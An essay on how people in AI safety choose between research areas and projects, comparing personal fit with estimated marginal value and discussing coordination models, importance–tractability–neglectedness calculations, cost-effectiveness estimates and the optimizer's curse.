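Reviewers struggle to tell which of several good projects will succeed, let alone which will reduce risk most. Someone choosing a job may therefore do better to rely on things they know more about, such as what they enjoy and do well. Personal fit is how much better or worse a particular person would do a job than the typical person who could take it.

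Even if choosing by personal fit works for each person, it may not produce the sensible spread of effort that the third premise of the case for intuition requires.

### Fit or marginal value

Researchers who have narrowed their options to a few areas of AI safety that all look valuable can choose among them in two ways, and most people in practice mix the two. One view is that they should stop comparing the areas and choose mainly by fit and excitement, because comparisons between areas are disputed but most people know fairly well what suits them. The other is that they should keep estimating marginal value and take the less appealing job if it would do more good. People who favour this second approach tend to see workers as fairly interchangeable, so they care more about which jobs get done than about who does them.

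Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he leans towards personal fit "to a degree that annoys effective altruists". Asked whether people should work on gradual improvements to safety measures or push for a much bigger change in how governments treat AI, he said both were valuable. As in his career advice, he would let fit decide when impact is so hard to compare.

A simple way to combine a job's importance with a researcher's personal fit is to multiply them. Suppose job A is three times as important as job B, meaning that a typical person would do three times as much good in it. A researcher who would be typical at A but five times as good as a typical person at B would do 3 units of good in A and 5 in B, so B is the better choice. If the researcher would be only twice as good as a typical person at B, the totals are 3 and 2, and A is better.

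Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so it also matters how accurately people can judge each one. As in the earlier selection model, the gain from choosing depends on the spread of values multiplied by the accuracy of judgement. The table uses invented figures for someone choosing among ten jobs who judges fit with an accuracy of 0.6. In this example, importance and fit are unrelated, and importance varies much more (the standard deviations of their logarithms are 1.5 and 0.8 respectively).

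| Basis for choosing | Value when accuracy about importance is 0.2 | Value when accuracy about importance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance alone | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Fit alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Both | 2.4 | 3.9 |

Each value is roughly how many times better the chosen job typically is than the middling job of the ten. Fit is the better guide when people can barely judge importance, even though fit varies less, but relying on fit alone loses a lot of value when they can judge importance moderately well. Using both is best in either case, so even a noisy estimate of importance deserves some weight.

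Karnofsky would use fit only to choose among options that already look competitive. These options differ less in importance than jobs in general do, so fit should count for more in choosing among them.

### Whether exciting work is also useful

The job someone finds most exciting is unlikely to be the one that does the most good. Prestige, location, colleagues and friends' opinions all influence which jobs people prefer, and there is no obvious reason for these to favour the jobs that most reduce the risk from AI. Someone who wants a particular job also has a motive to overrate how much good it would do.

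The usual reply is that motivation affects the quality of the work. If the best people in a role achieve many times as much as the typical person, and becoming one of them takes years of close attention, someone who finds the work dull will probably never get there. Excitement can therefore make someone more useful, but only by improving their fit. In the example above, enthusiasm for job B makes it the better choice only if it helps the researcher do the job more than three times as well as a typical person.

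People may also need less enthusiasm for a particular topic than they think. Much of what they enjoy about a job is general, such as fast feedback, technical puzzles or a close team, and they could find the same things in a more important project. Outstanding work also doesn't always require being the best at one thing. A person in the top 5% at each of two unrelated skills is one in 400, and at three such skills one in 8,000. Someone fairly good at both machine learning and drafting law could be one of very few candidates for a job that needs both, even without a strong passion for either.

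Karnofsky worries about people forcing themselves into jobs they hate because the jobs are supposed to have a high impact. Besides the harm to those people, he thinks a community whose members' lives predictably get worse is a very bad idea, and the interviewer added that nobody would want to join it. This is a good reason to rule out miserable jobs, but it doesn't help much with the more common choice between a job someone would love and a more important one they would merely like. A person facing that choice could ask someone with no stake in it to estimate how important the two jobs are, since motivated reasoning mainly distorts judgments of importance.

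### Choices that depend on other people

The value of a job can also depend on where other people choose to work. For example, people who care about safety could gather at the most responsible AI company or spread out across all the AI companies. People often do better work among like-minded colleagues, but a few safety-minded employees at a careless company might persuade it to adopt cheap safety measures it would otherwise ignore.

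Karnofsky suggested that eight or nine out of ten such people should go to the company they consider most responsible, and one or two to the others. Anthropic, his employer, would gain from this rule if applicants consider it the most responsible company. He gave two reasons against sending more people to careless companies. If most of the best safety staff went to them, being careful would no longer help a company recruit. Companies also tend to move other employees into safety work when their safety staff leave, so a newcomer might only fill a gap the company would have filled anyway.

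No single person can follow an eight-in-ten rule, so Karnofsky proposed that people ask themselves where they fall in the distribution, or choose at random. Random choice works fairly well with large numbers of people. If 100 people each have a 15% chance of joining one of five less careful companies, about 15 will do so, or three per company on average. But there is still about a one-in-five chance that at least one company gets nobody, which the interviewer particularly wanted to avoid. People could mostly prevent this if they could see where others had already gone.

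### Coordination without a planner

Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate in this way all the time. He contrasted them with a group of people shelling peas, who would shell just as many if each sat in a separate room. Scientists cut off from one another would soon run out of good problems. He compared published results in science to market prices, which guide producers who have never met.

The comparison with a market is weaker for AI safety. In a market, when buyers want more of something, its price rises and producers make more of it. A published result on detecting deception shows what one team found, but readers can learn little from it about how much a further study would reduce risk. Polanyi's other comparison, with helpers working on a jigsaw puzzle in view of each other, has a similar weakness. The helpers can see at once whether a piece fits, but an AI safety project can look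 useful for years and do no good.

Polanyi also asked how scientists could form a view of science as a whole when each understands only a tiny part of it. He argued that each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and that these overlapping areas of competence connect even distant fields like astronomy and medicine. AI safety seems to have less of this overlap. An alignment researcher can probably judge a study of model security, but few people can compare that study with a draft bill or a student fellowship.

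Polanyi's best evidence for choosing by talent was the chair of physics at Manchester. Over about 30 years, the university appointed four eminent physicists in turn, each in a speciality that was then rare: spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. He concluded that a university should hire the ablest candidate and ignore lists of neglected subjects, although some of his colleagues feared that this would favour fashionable subjects. Manchester covered new subjects well, but only because each already had an outstanding physicist. A funder that waits for an outstanding candidate may never start a system for sharing security incidents, because nobody has yet had the chance to become known for running one.

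AI safety is also less decentralised than the science Polanyi described. In Manifund's survey of funders, Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total funding expected for 2026. Polanyi said it didn't matter whether grants came from a few sources or many, as long as each followed scientific opinion about merit. But when one funder provides so much of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field, and other funders may be too small to correct them.

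People who choose purely by fit still choose among jobs that somebody has decided to pay for. Karnofsky suggests that applicants look mostly at organisations with many openings, though he adds that they may want to lean towards non-profits to avoid having too many companies to consider. If people follow this advice, the spread of effort will largely reflect employers' hiring budgets. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) similarly argues that institutions inside and outside science help determine how scientists divide up their work.

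### How self-interest can spread effort

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) used a simple model to show that self-interested scientists can sometimes spread themselves across methods better than scientists who just want to find the truth. In his example, chemists want to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-ray photographs are more promising. If every chemist therefore uses X-ray photographs, and only guesswork would have worked, they never find the structure.

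Kitcher's formula for the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited people and k is how quickly extra people help. The first few people add the most. He assumes that at most one method will work, so the two chances can be added together.

Suppose there are 30 chemists, p is 0.6 for method I and 0.3 for method II, and k is 0.2. The best split is where moving a chemist in either direction would lower the total. For N chemists, it puts (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k on method I, which is 16.7 here and rounds to 17.

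| Chemists on I and II | Method I succeeds | Method II succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 17 and 13 (best split) | 58.0% | 27.8% | 85.8% |
| 21 and 9 (self-interest) | 59.1% | 25.0% | 84.1% |

Now suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. With all 30 chemists on method I, each has a 2.0% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to method II would be its only user and would have a 5.4% chance. More chemists will follow until the two methods offer nearly the same chance, which happens with 21 on method I and nine on method II. (Kitcher's approximate formula, p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), gives 20 on method I.) This split is almost as good for the community's chances as the best one, even though nobody planned it and none of the chemists cares about those chances.

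Individual choice works less well if a method needs a minimum number of people to be useful. Kitcher also considered an S-shaped curve, in which the first few people achieve little, the next few help a lot and later ones add little. Suppose each method needs ten people to reach its full chance of success. A lone chemist who switched to method II would have only a 0.8% chance of the prize, compared with 2.0% for staying. Nobody switches, so the community's chance of success stays at 60%, although any split with at least ten people on each method would raise it to 90%.

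Kitcher's solution was to have people move in groups. If the head of a laboratory takes five chemists to method II, each of them has a 3% chance of the prize. Others then gain by joining them, until 20 chemists are on method I and ten on method II. In AI safety, a funder could similarly pay a whole team to start on a neglected problem when no researcher would gain by starting alone.

### Rewards for coming first

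In Kitcher's model, the prize goes to whoever solves the problem first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this custom helps science spread its effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains why. Rewarding only the winner attracts more scientists to the most promising project than rewarding them for a project's expected value would, but they don't all join it, because they would have to share the credit with too many others.

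Romero objects that scientists get credit when they publish, before anyone knows whether the result will replicate. When the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in early-stage cancer research, it confirmed only 11% of them. Other researchers had cited the unconfirmed studies about as often as the rest. If the first team to publish gets nearly all the credit, few people have a reason to check its work.

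This is a serious problem for AI safety, where a second success can be very valuable. If one team reports that its test catches deceptive models, companies may rely on the test, and another team that finds a flaw in it could prevent a disaster. The chemists in Kitcher's model can also recognise a correct answer, so the prize rewards exactly what the community wants. But nobody can tell which AI safety researcher has prevented a catastrophe, so researchers compete for publications, citations and jobs instead.

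### What researchers need to know

To spread out well, the chemists need to know how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to work with a given number of people. Kitcher admitted that this was an idealisation, but thought that real scientists have a rough sense of when a method has too many people or too few.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who each joined the project where they expected to add most. The two projects were equally valuable and could reach the same chance of success, but the harder one needed more people to get there. When everyone could see what everyone else was doing, the scientists spread out as the theory predicted. When each could see only about 37% of the others, most chose the easier project. When each could see less than about 13%, nobody worked on the harder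 one. The scientists didn't know how many others were already on the easier project, so they overestimated how much they would add to it.

Disagreement about how hard the projects were did less damage. When the scientists had full information about each other but different beliefs about difficulty, between 1% and 12% of them chose the wrong project in the simulations, again mostly the easier one. With only 50 scientists, however, about 17% wrongly chose the harder project.

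Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists could correct for missing information by treating the colleagues they know as a sample. People mostly hear about work similar to their own, so the sample would be biased. Scientists would also need to know how many people work in the field, and in AI safety even careful counts, such as McAleese's and Olson's, differ widely.

Public lists of who is working on what could therefore improve people's choices without anyone ranking the projects. The lists would need to include work that hasn't been published yet, because papers may show what other researchers were doing a year ago. But the lists wouldn't show how likely each project is to succeed, which researchers often can't predict.

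### When everyone follows the same evidence

Sharing more information can also make a community less reliable. In computer simulations, Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more likely to reach the right answer when its members know less about one another's experimental results, although it takes longer to get there.

For example, an existing method might be known to work half the time, while a new one really works 60% of the time. Five scientists each try the new method ten times, and anyone who sees it succeed in fewer than half the trials gives it up. If they pool their 50 results, there is about a 6% chance that all five wrongly give up. If each sees only their own ten, there is a 60% chance that at least one gives up, but only about a one-in-8,000 chance that all of them do. Anyone who carries on can later show the others that they were wrong to give up.

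Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in much this way. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant species clearly. Most researchers reasonably trusted such a large study and stopped looking for a bacterial cause. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall eventually won a Nobel Prize for showing that the bacteria cause most ulcers.

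Scientists can also keep an unpopular idea alive by being stubborn. In models of this kind, either strong prior beliefs or limited sharing of results can stop a community from settling on a method too early. But with both together, the scientists may never agree on the better method, even after the evidence has been gathered. Disagreement is therefore useful only for a while, and AI safety may have less time for it than ulcer research did.

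Simulations like these don't justify keeping results secret. An AI safety researcher can know what everyone else is working on and what they have found, and still reasonably continue with an idea most colleagues have abandoned. This is easier if at least one funder will support the work.

### The pull of easier problems

Some alignment researchers think most of their field has drifted towards problems that are easy to make progress on. They consider the hardest question to be how to control AI systems far more capable than people. A newcomer who works on that question may have nothing to show after a year, whereas one who measures a fault in today's models can publish within months, get a job and train the next group of students. Organisations that hire strong engineers reinforce the pattern, since engineers are good at making quick progress on well-defined tasks but may have spent little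 time asking which tasks matter.

This can happen even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose that 50 people start on the hard problem each year and another 50 on an easier one. If half of the people on the hard problem leave the field each year, but only 10% of those on the easier one do, there will eventually be about 100 people working on the hard problem and 500 on the easier one.

The imbalance might still be justified, because tractability is a good reason to prefer a project. Karnofsky sees the clear goals of current work as a major improvement, and says a little less risk for a little effort would be "phenomenal". Others argue that critics reject useful work because it doesn't solve the whole problem. Some language researchers once dismissed neural networks for missing the true essence of language, yet the networks kept improving. Work that leaves the hardest question open can also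 help in other ways, for example when a demonstration of dangerous behaviour persuades officials to act.

These replies show that easier work can be valuable, but not that it should attract five times as many people. In Kitcher's model, too, it was right to put more people on the more promising method but keep some on the other. To tell whether alignment research has shifted too far towards easier work, someone would need to estimate what a few more people could achieve on the hardest problems. It would also help to know why earlier researchers left those problems. If they ran out of ideas, hiring more people may achieve little, but if they ran out of money, a funder could fix that.

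### The case for a central plan

If separate choices leave gaps, one solution is a plan for the whole field. Supporters want a short public document that sets out everything needed to make AI safe, so that people can see where their work fits and what is missing. They compare working without a plan to a skilled carpenter spending months on a door for a community centre, then finding that the building is an open-air pavilion with no walls. Coordinating well with others working on the door wouldn't have helped, because the building didn't need one.

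Supporters of a plan look for gaps by asking, for each project, whether AI would be safe if that project succeeded completely. For example, if researchers invented a way to control even a highly capable AI system that wants to escape, somebody would still have to make sure that every developer used the method. An agreement between the United States and China to develop AI carefully would need enforcement, and might not cover other countries or small groups. Like Dickens, supporters of a plan think that too few people work on getting safety methods adopted and enforced.

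They accept that any first version would be badly flawed. Publishing it would expose the flaws and attract people to fix them, and critics would be expected to offer something better. This seems useful for spotting missing work, but a plan that only lists misuse, accidents and enforcement as problems to solve doesn't help anyone choose between two studies. The Royal Society's list of neglected subjects had a similar problem. It did recommend a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody ever mentioned this to Polanyi, a professor of chemistry at Manchester.

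A more serious objection is that a plan could exclude an unexpected idea that would have worked. In January 1945, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb followed a few months later, and Polanyi regarded it as relativity's first technical application. A planner looking for useful research in 1905 would probably not have chosen relativity. But the bomb came 40 years after the theory, and few people in AI safety are confident of having that long.

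Supporters of a plan reply that the plan itself can be to try many ideas. For example, the field could agree to do this for two years and then concentrate on the ideas that had gone best. Kitcher's model gives this reply some support. Suppose the 30 chemists wrongly think that method II has at most a 1% chance of success, when it is really 30%. Self-interested chemists would all stay with method I and have a 60% chance of finding the structure. A planner with the same mistaken belief would still put five people on method II, because the last five on method I add so little. That would raise the real chance of finding the structure to 79%.

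The planner does better here by deliberately backing an idea that almost nobody believes in. A real planner might not do so, especially if colleagues or donors would object to spending money on a 1% chance. A real planner would also have many more than two methods to consider. If they had to choose five of 50 unlikely ideas, they would need some way to compare the ideas' chances.

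## Ranking by calculation

A planner choosing five of 50 unlikely ideas could estimate how much good each would do per researcher or per dollar, then fund those with the highest estimates. Charity evaluators rank health programmes this way, and many of their numbers come from trials. In AI safety most of the inputs are guesses, so it isn't obvious that multiplying several of them works better than guessing the answer directly.

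### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Around 2013 Karnofsky developed the best-known framework for comparing causes, which rests on three factors. In late 2014 Cotton-Barratt gave each of them a unit:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is marginal value. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours turns tractability into a question that people can try to answer: if resources for a problem doubled, what fraction of it would we expect to solve?

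The table applies the formula to two areas of AI safety, with invented inputs.

| | Detecting deceptive models | Sharing incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving the whole problem | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Importance (units per 1% solved) | 10 | 1 |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 10% | 20% |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more resources) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| People working on it now | 200 | 5 |
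| Neglectedness (% increase per extra person) | 0.5 | 20 |
| Good done per extra person | 0.5 units | 4 units |

The next person would do eight times as much good working on incident reports, mostly because neglectedness differs by a factor of 40. A funder can see how much better one option is because the formula gives an answer in units of good done, unlike surveys in which experts score importance and tractability on a scale.

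All three factors have to describe the same problem. Someone might use the importance of all technical safety research but count only the 200 people who work on deception. If 600 people do technical safety research, their answer would be three times too high.

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on rough calculations of this kind (ITN stands for the three factors), describes a less obvious mistake. An analyst may count the whole of an enormous problem, such as how humanity should divide up the resources of space, when people today can work on only a small part of it. Doubling the effort may then solve almost none of the problem, however few people are working on it. The essay suggests that the analyst can count only the accessible part and reduce the importance to match.

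The formula is also unnecessary if somebody can estimate marginal value directly. A funder deciding whether to pay for a fourth auditor can estimate what the fourth would add without working out the size of the whole problem of auditing AI companies. Estimating directly also works better when a fourth auditor would add more than the third did.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Tractability is often the hardest factor to estimate, because nobody knows how much work a problem like detecting deception will take. But we can use that ignorance to estimate roughly how quickly returns diminish.

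Imagine a problem that could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years. Someone with no idea where in that range the answer lies might give equal probability to each tenfold step: a third to 10–100 researcher-years, a third to 100–1,000 and a third to 1,000–10,000. The chance that x researcher-years will be enough is then

P(x) = log₁₀(x / 10) / 3

Each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years therefore adds 10 points, but going from 1,000 to 1,100 adds only 1.4. The value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work on the problem. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the expected benefits of work on such problems often rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested.

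This explains why neglectedness can matter so much. If two problems are equally important and we are equally unsure how hard they are, but one will receive a tenth as much work, an extra researcher is worth ten times as much there. Tractability varies less. If one problem's possible difficulties spanned three tenfold steps and another's spanned six, doubling the work would add 10 points for the first and 5 for the second, so their tractability would differ only by a factor of two.

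Mathematics provides some evidence for logarithmic returns. According to *Most problems don't differ dramatically in tractability (under certain assumptions)*, the percentage of conjectures proved each year has stayed roughly constant while the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, since exponentially growing effort would yield steady progress.

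The curve fits badly when people know a lot about the work involved. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, gave the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a repetitive part that takes 1,000 units of work, so the first 999 units can't finish the task. A system for sharing security incidents might be like this if every company has to sign a legal agreement before anyone can share a report.

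### Whether to prepare for early or late AI

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies logarithmic returns to a choice within AI safety, between work that helps mainly if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and work that helps mainly if it arrives in the following 50. Almost everyone at the time thought later arrival much more likely, which seems to favour the second kind of work. But a problem that arrives later will also have received much more work by then, so an extra year of work on it now adds less.

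His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of early-scenario work / value of later-scenario work = (p₁ / p₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (r₂ / r₁)

Here 1 stands for the early scenario and 2 for the later one. The probability of each scenario is p, and r is the total work its problem will have received by the time AI arrives. The remaining factor, n, is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. It favours the early scenario because researchers have a better idea of what AI will look like soon than in 50 years.

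Eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, estimated the first ratio after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without discussion.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (early / later) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work (early / later) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives (later / early) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
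| Work done so far (later / early) | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario would be about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. Multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and the highest give 153. Someone could therefore use the model to defend a strong preference in either direction, depending on whose estimates they trusted.

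The first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so if one researcher raises the total done so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives. But one researcher adds a larger percentage to a smaller field, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already had. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes later-scenario work about one and a half times as valuable.

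Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two. His conclusions were fairly modest. The firmest was that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought that work on the later scenario should aim mainly to bring in more people, and that the field might be neglecting the early scenario because people are reluctant to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

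The assumption that early arrival was unlikely looks less plausible now. The 20-year period runs to 2035, and many of the dates that people in the field now discuss fall within it. One recent comparison of scenarios used 2027, 2035 and 2045 as the years in which AI might fully automate AI research. If the two periods are equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both results now favour the early scenario.

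But the other inputs have changed too. A lot of safety research now studies existing models, so more of the work so far is probably relevant to early arrival. If the early scenario has had five times as much work as the later one, the second model gives 0.2, which again favours later-scenario work. Anyone using the models today would need to re-estimate every ratio.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) used a more detailed model to study a related question, how fast funders should spend their money. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) In their model, money buys either research or influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns a return. The best spending rate was about 25–35% of the funders' capital a year if the median forecast for AGI was 2030, and roughly 5–15% if it was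 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

The best rate therefore depended heavily on the inputs, but the advice to spend faster held in all of these cases. Funders have since greatly increased their spending, so the advice may no longer apply. The model is still a good example of how rough calculations can help, because a funder could learn that 3% was probably too low without knowing when AGI would arrive.

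### Field-building programmes

Calculations can also compare individual programmes. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models of several field-building programmes. The models estimate how much useful research each programme causes. The Center chose not to estimate how much each one reduced the risk of catastrophe, because that would require strong assumptions about how research leads to safety.

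Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability and at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models hard to fool with specially designed inputs. A year of work by a more capable researcher or on a more relevant topic counts for more, and a later year counts for less. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs expected with it minus the number expected without it.

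| Programme | Aimed at | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | Students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | Students | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group | Students | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | Students | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Professionals | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | Professionals | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
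| Social event at NeurIPS | Professionals | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event is estimated to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, though the fellowship also had aims besides technical safety research, which the models don't include. The event cost $5,200 for an estimated 150 QARYs, or about $35 per QARY. That is hard to believe, and even if it is right, a funder couldn't spend $5 million on similar parties because there are too few large conferences.

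The centre also modelled an imaginary prize for research on stopping AI systems from seeking power. It resembled a real competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, but had $15,000 less in awards and a more relevant topic. The centre estimated its benefit at 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the real competition. Since smaller awards would hardly attract more research, the 19-fold difference must come from the centre's judgement of how relevant the topic is. Judging relevance is part of research taste, so the calculation relies on intuition for the input that most affects the result.

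The choice between students and professionals depends on the value of future research. The centre assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, partly because a researcher who joins a tiny field early can help it grow. A student who starts a programme now may finish a PhD in about eight years, and at that rate six research years at that point would be worth one today. Others think that later research will be more valuable, because researchers will have more advanced AI models to study. If its value rose by 20% a year, less than a quarter of a research year eight years from now would be worth a full one today.

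The assumed discount can reverse the ranking. At 20%, undergraduate stipends are slightly less cost-effective than the Trojan Detection Challenge. If all the students' research came eight years later and the discount were zero, the stipends would be about five times as cost-effective as the competition. People who disagree about the programmes can therefore trace much of their disagreement to the discount they use.

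The work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders has no value in QARYs, so a funder can't use the table to compare a workshop with a draft bill. The models also leave out ways programmes depend on each other. A workshop may seem effective partly because earlier student programmes trained its participants.

### Videos about AI safety

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Chen and Abramovitch tried to compare channels that explain AI risk. Chen works at Manifund, which has funded such videos and was considering funding more. The unit of comparison, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, is the time people spend watching multiplied by three scores, which rate how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

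Good channels achieved about 150–300 of these minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. Well-produced videos of 5–30 minutes did better than long podcasts and short clips.

The creators soon found large errors. Trazzi, who posts short clips on TikTok, calculated that they had earned 389 minutes per dollar rather than 18, because the study had underestimated viewing time and overestimated cost. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included unpaid work, but even at that cost, Trazzi's viewing figures gave 160 minutes per dollar. In comments on another version of the study, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Robert Miles argued that it had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. It had assumed his videos cost $1 million, when his grants came to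 about $300,000, and had left out his appearances on a larger channel. Chen replied that the $1 million probably included the value of unpaid time.

Even with better data, people could still disagree about what to count. Dickens thought that someone's hundredth minute of watching probably matters far less than the first, and that the study therefore overrated long videos. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, and the next channel had 36. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone changes career because of a one-minute video.

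If the goal is action, though, minutes may be the wrong unit. A video from Siliconversations, a channel the study left out, urged viewers to email their political representatives and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A more polished video from another channel promoted the same emailing tool and had 1.4 million views, but apparently led to far fewer emails.

The score for audience quality also had a narrow basis. Miles's audience scored 12, three times as high as another popular channel's, largely because about 50 people mentioned him when Abramovitch asked which AI safety creators they watched. Abramovitch met around 46 of them at a San Francisco workspace and a regular social event.

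These objections make the ranking unreliable, but the creators could raise them only because Chen and Abramovitch had published their formula and data. If Manifund's staff had chosen channels by intuition, they might have made the same mistakes, and Miles would have had no figure to correct. However, the study measured average cost-effectiveness, whereas a funder needs to know how much good an additional dollar would do.

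### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if a funder picks the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates as a whole are neither too high nor too low. Some options look better than they are and others look worse, and the one that looks best tends to be one whose estimate is too high.

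If a funder estimates the value of three equally good projects, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one unit, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 units on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that this average rises to about two units with 30 projects. A longer list is more likely to include an excellent project, but also more likely to include a weaker one that looks excellent because its value was overestimated.

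The curse weakens as the projects' true values move further apart. If the true values of the three projects are one unit apart, the funder chooses the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54 units on average. If they are two units apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Smith and Winkler originally published much smaller overestimates for these cases because of a mistake in their simulation. They corrected the figures after a reader noticed the mistake (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

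### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before comparing them. The corrected value is

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × average

where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²). The larger the errors are relative to the real differences between projects, the less weight the estimate gets.

In an invented example, the average project is worth 10 units, and true values have a standard deviation of 10. A funder is comparing an experiment on reward hacking with a campaign for a new law.

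| | Experiment | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 30 | 60 |
| Spread of errors | 5 | 30 |
| Weight on the estimate (α) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Corrected value | 26 | 15 |

The campaign's estimate is twice as high, but the experiment is the better choice after the correction. Funders needn't always avoid uncertain projects, though. If the true values of campaigns have a standard deviation of 60, the campaign's α is also 0.8 and its corrected value is 50. High estimates for a speculative type of project can be justified if the best projects of that type really are exceptional.

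In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable programmes. Half had fairly reliable estimates. The other half were no more effective on average, but their estimates had errors four times as large. A funder who picked the programme with the highest estimate chose an uncertain one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A funder who ignored all the uncertain programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives. After the correction, the first funder picked a reliable programme 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two types 75% of the time.

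The correction leaves the order unchanged when every estimate is equally uncertain, but it can still affect whether the top project is worth funding. If errors are independent of true values, α equals the square of judgement accuracy, so it is 0.36 at an accuracy of 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.3. In the earlier selection model, project values were spread on a logarithmic scale, so the correction shrinks the logarithm of each estimate. Someone who estimates that a project is worth 100 times the median should expect about 5 times (100^0.36) with an accuracy of 0.6, or 1.5 times with an accuracy of 0.3. This is a good reason to doubt any single estimate that one AI safety project is vastly better than the rest.

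### How far to trust the correction

To use the correction, a funder needs to know how large the errors are. If a batch of estimates has a standard deviation of 50 and the errors have a standard deviation of 40, the true values have a standard deviation of 30 (because 50² − 40² = 30²). But nobody observes the errors directly. Two teams could estimate the same projects independently and compare results. This would reveal mistakes that only one team makes, but not those they share. Shared errors weaken the curse if they raise every estimate equally, but not if they favour one kind of project.

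GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that GiveWell instead mostly avoids the curse by adjusting important inputs sceptically. For example, titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the measured effect of deworming on income by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment. But titotal doubts that such adjustments are enough, since GiveWell examines each programme separately and may not allow for its own selection of the best-looking ones. Another response to the uncertainty is cluster thinking, which limits how far any single line of argument can sway a decision.

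A mistaken correction can itself do harm. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats to humanity. The researcher's estimates were often wrong by a factor of 100, and the top-ranked threat was typically overestimated by a factor of about 60,000. If this were right, the importance term for AI safety could be far too large.

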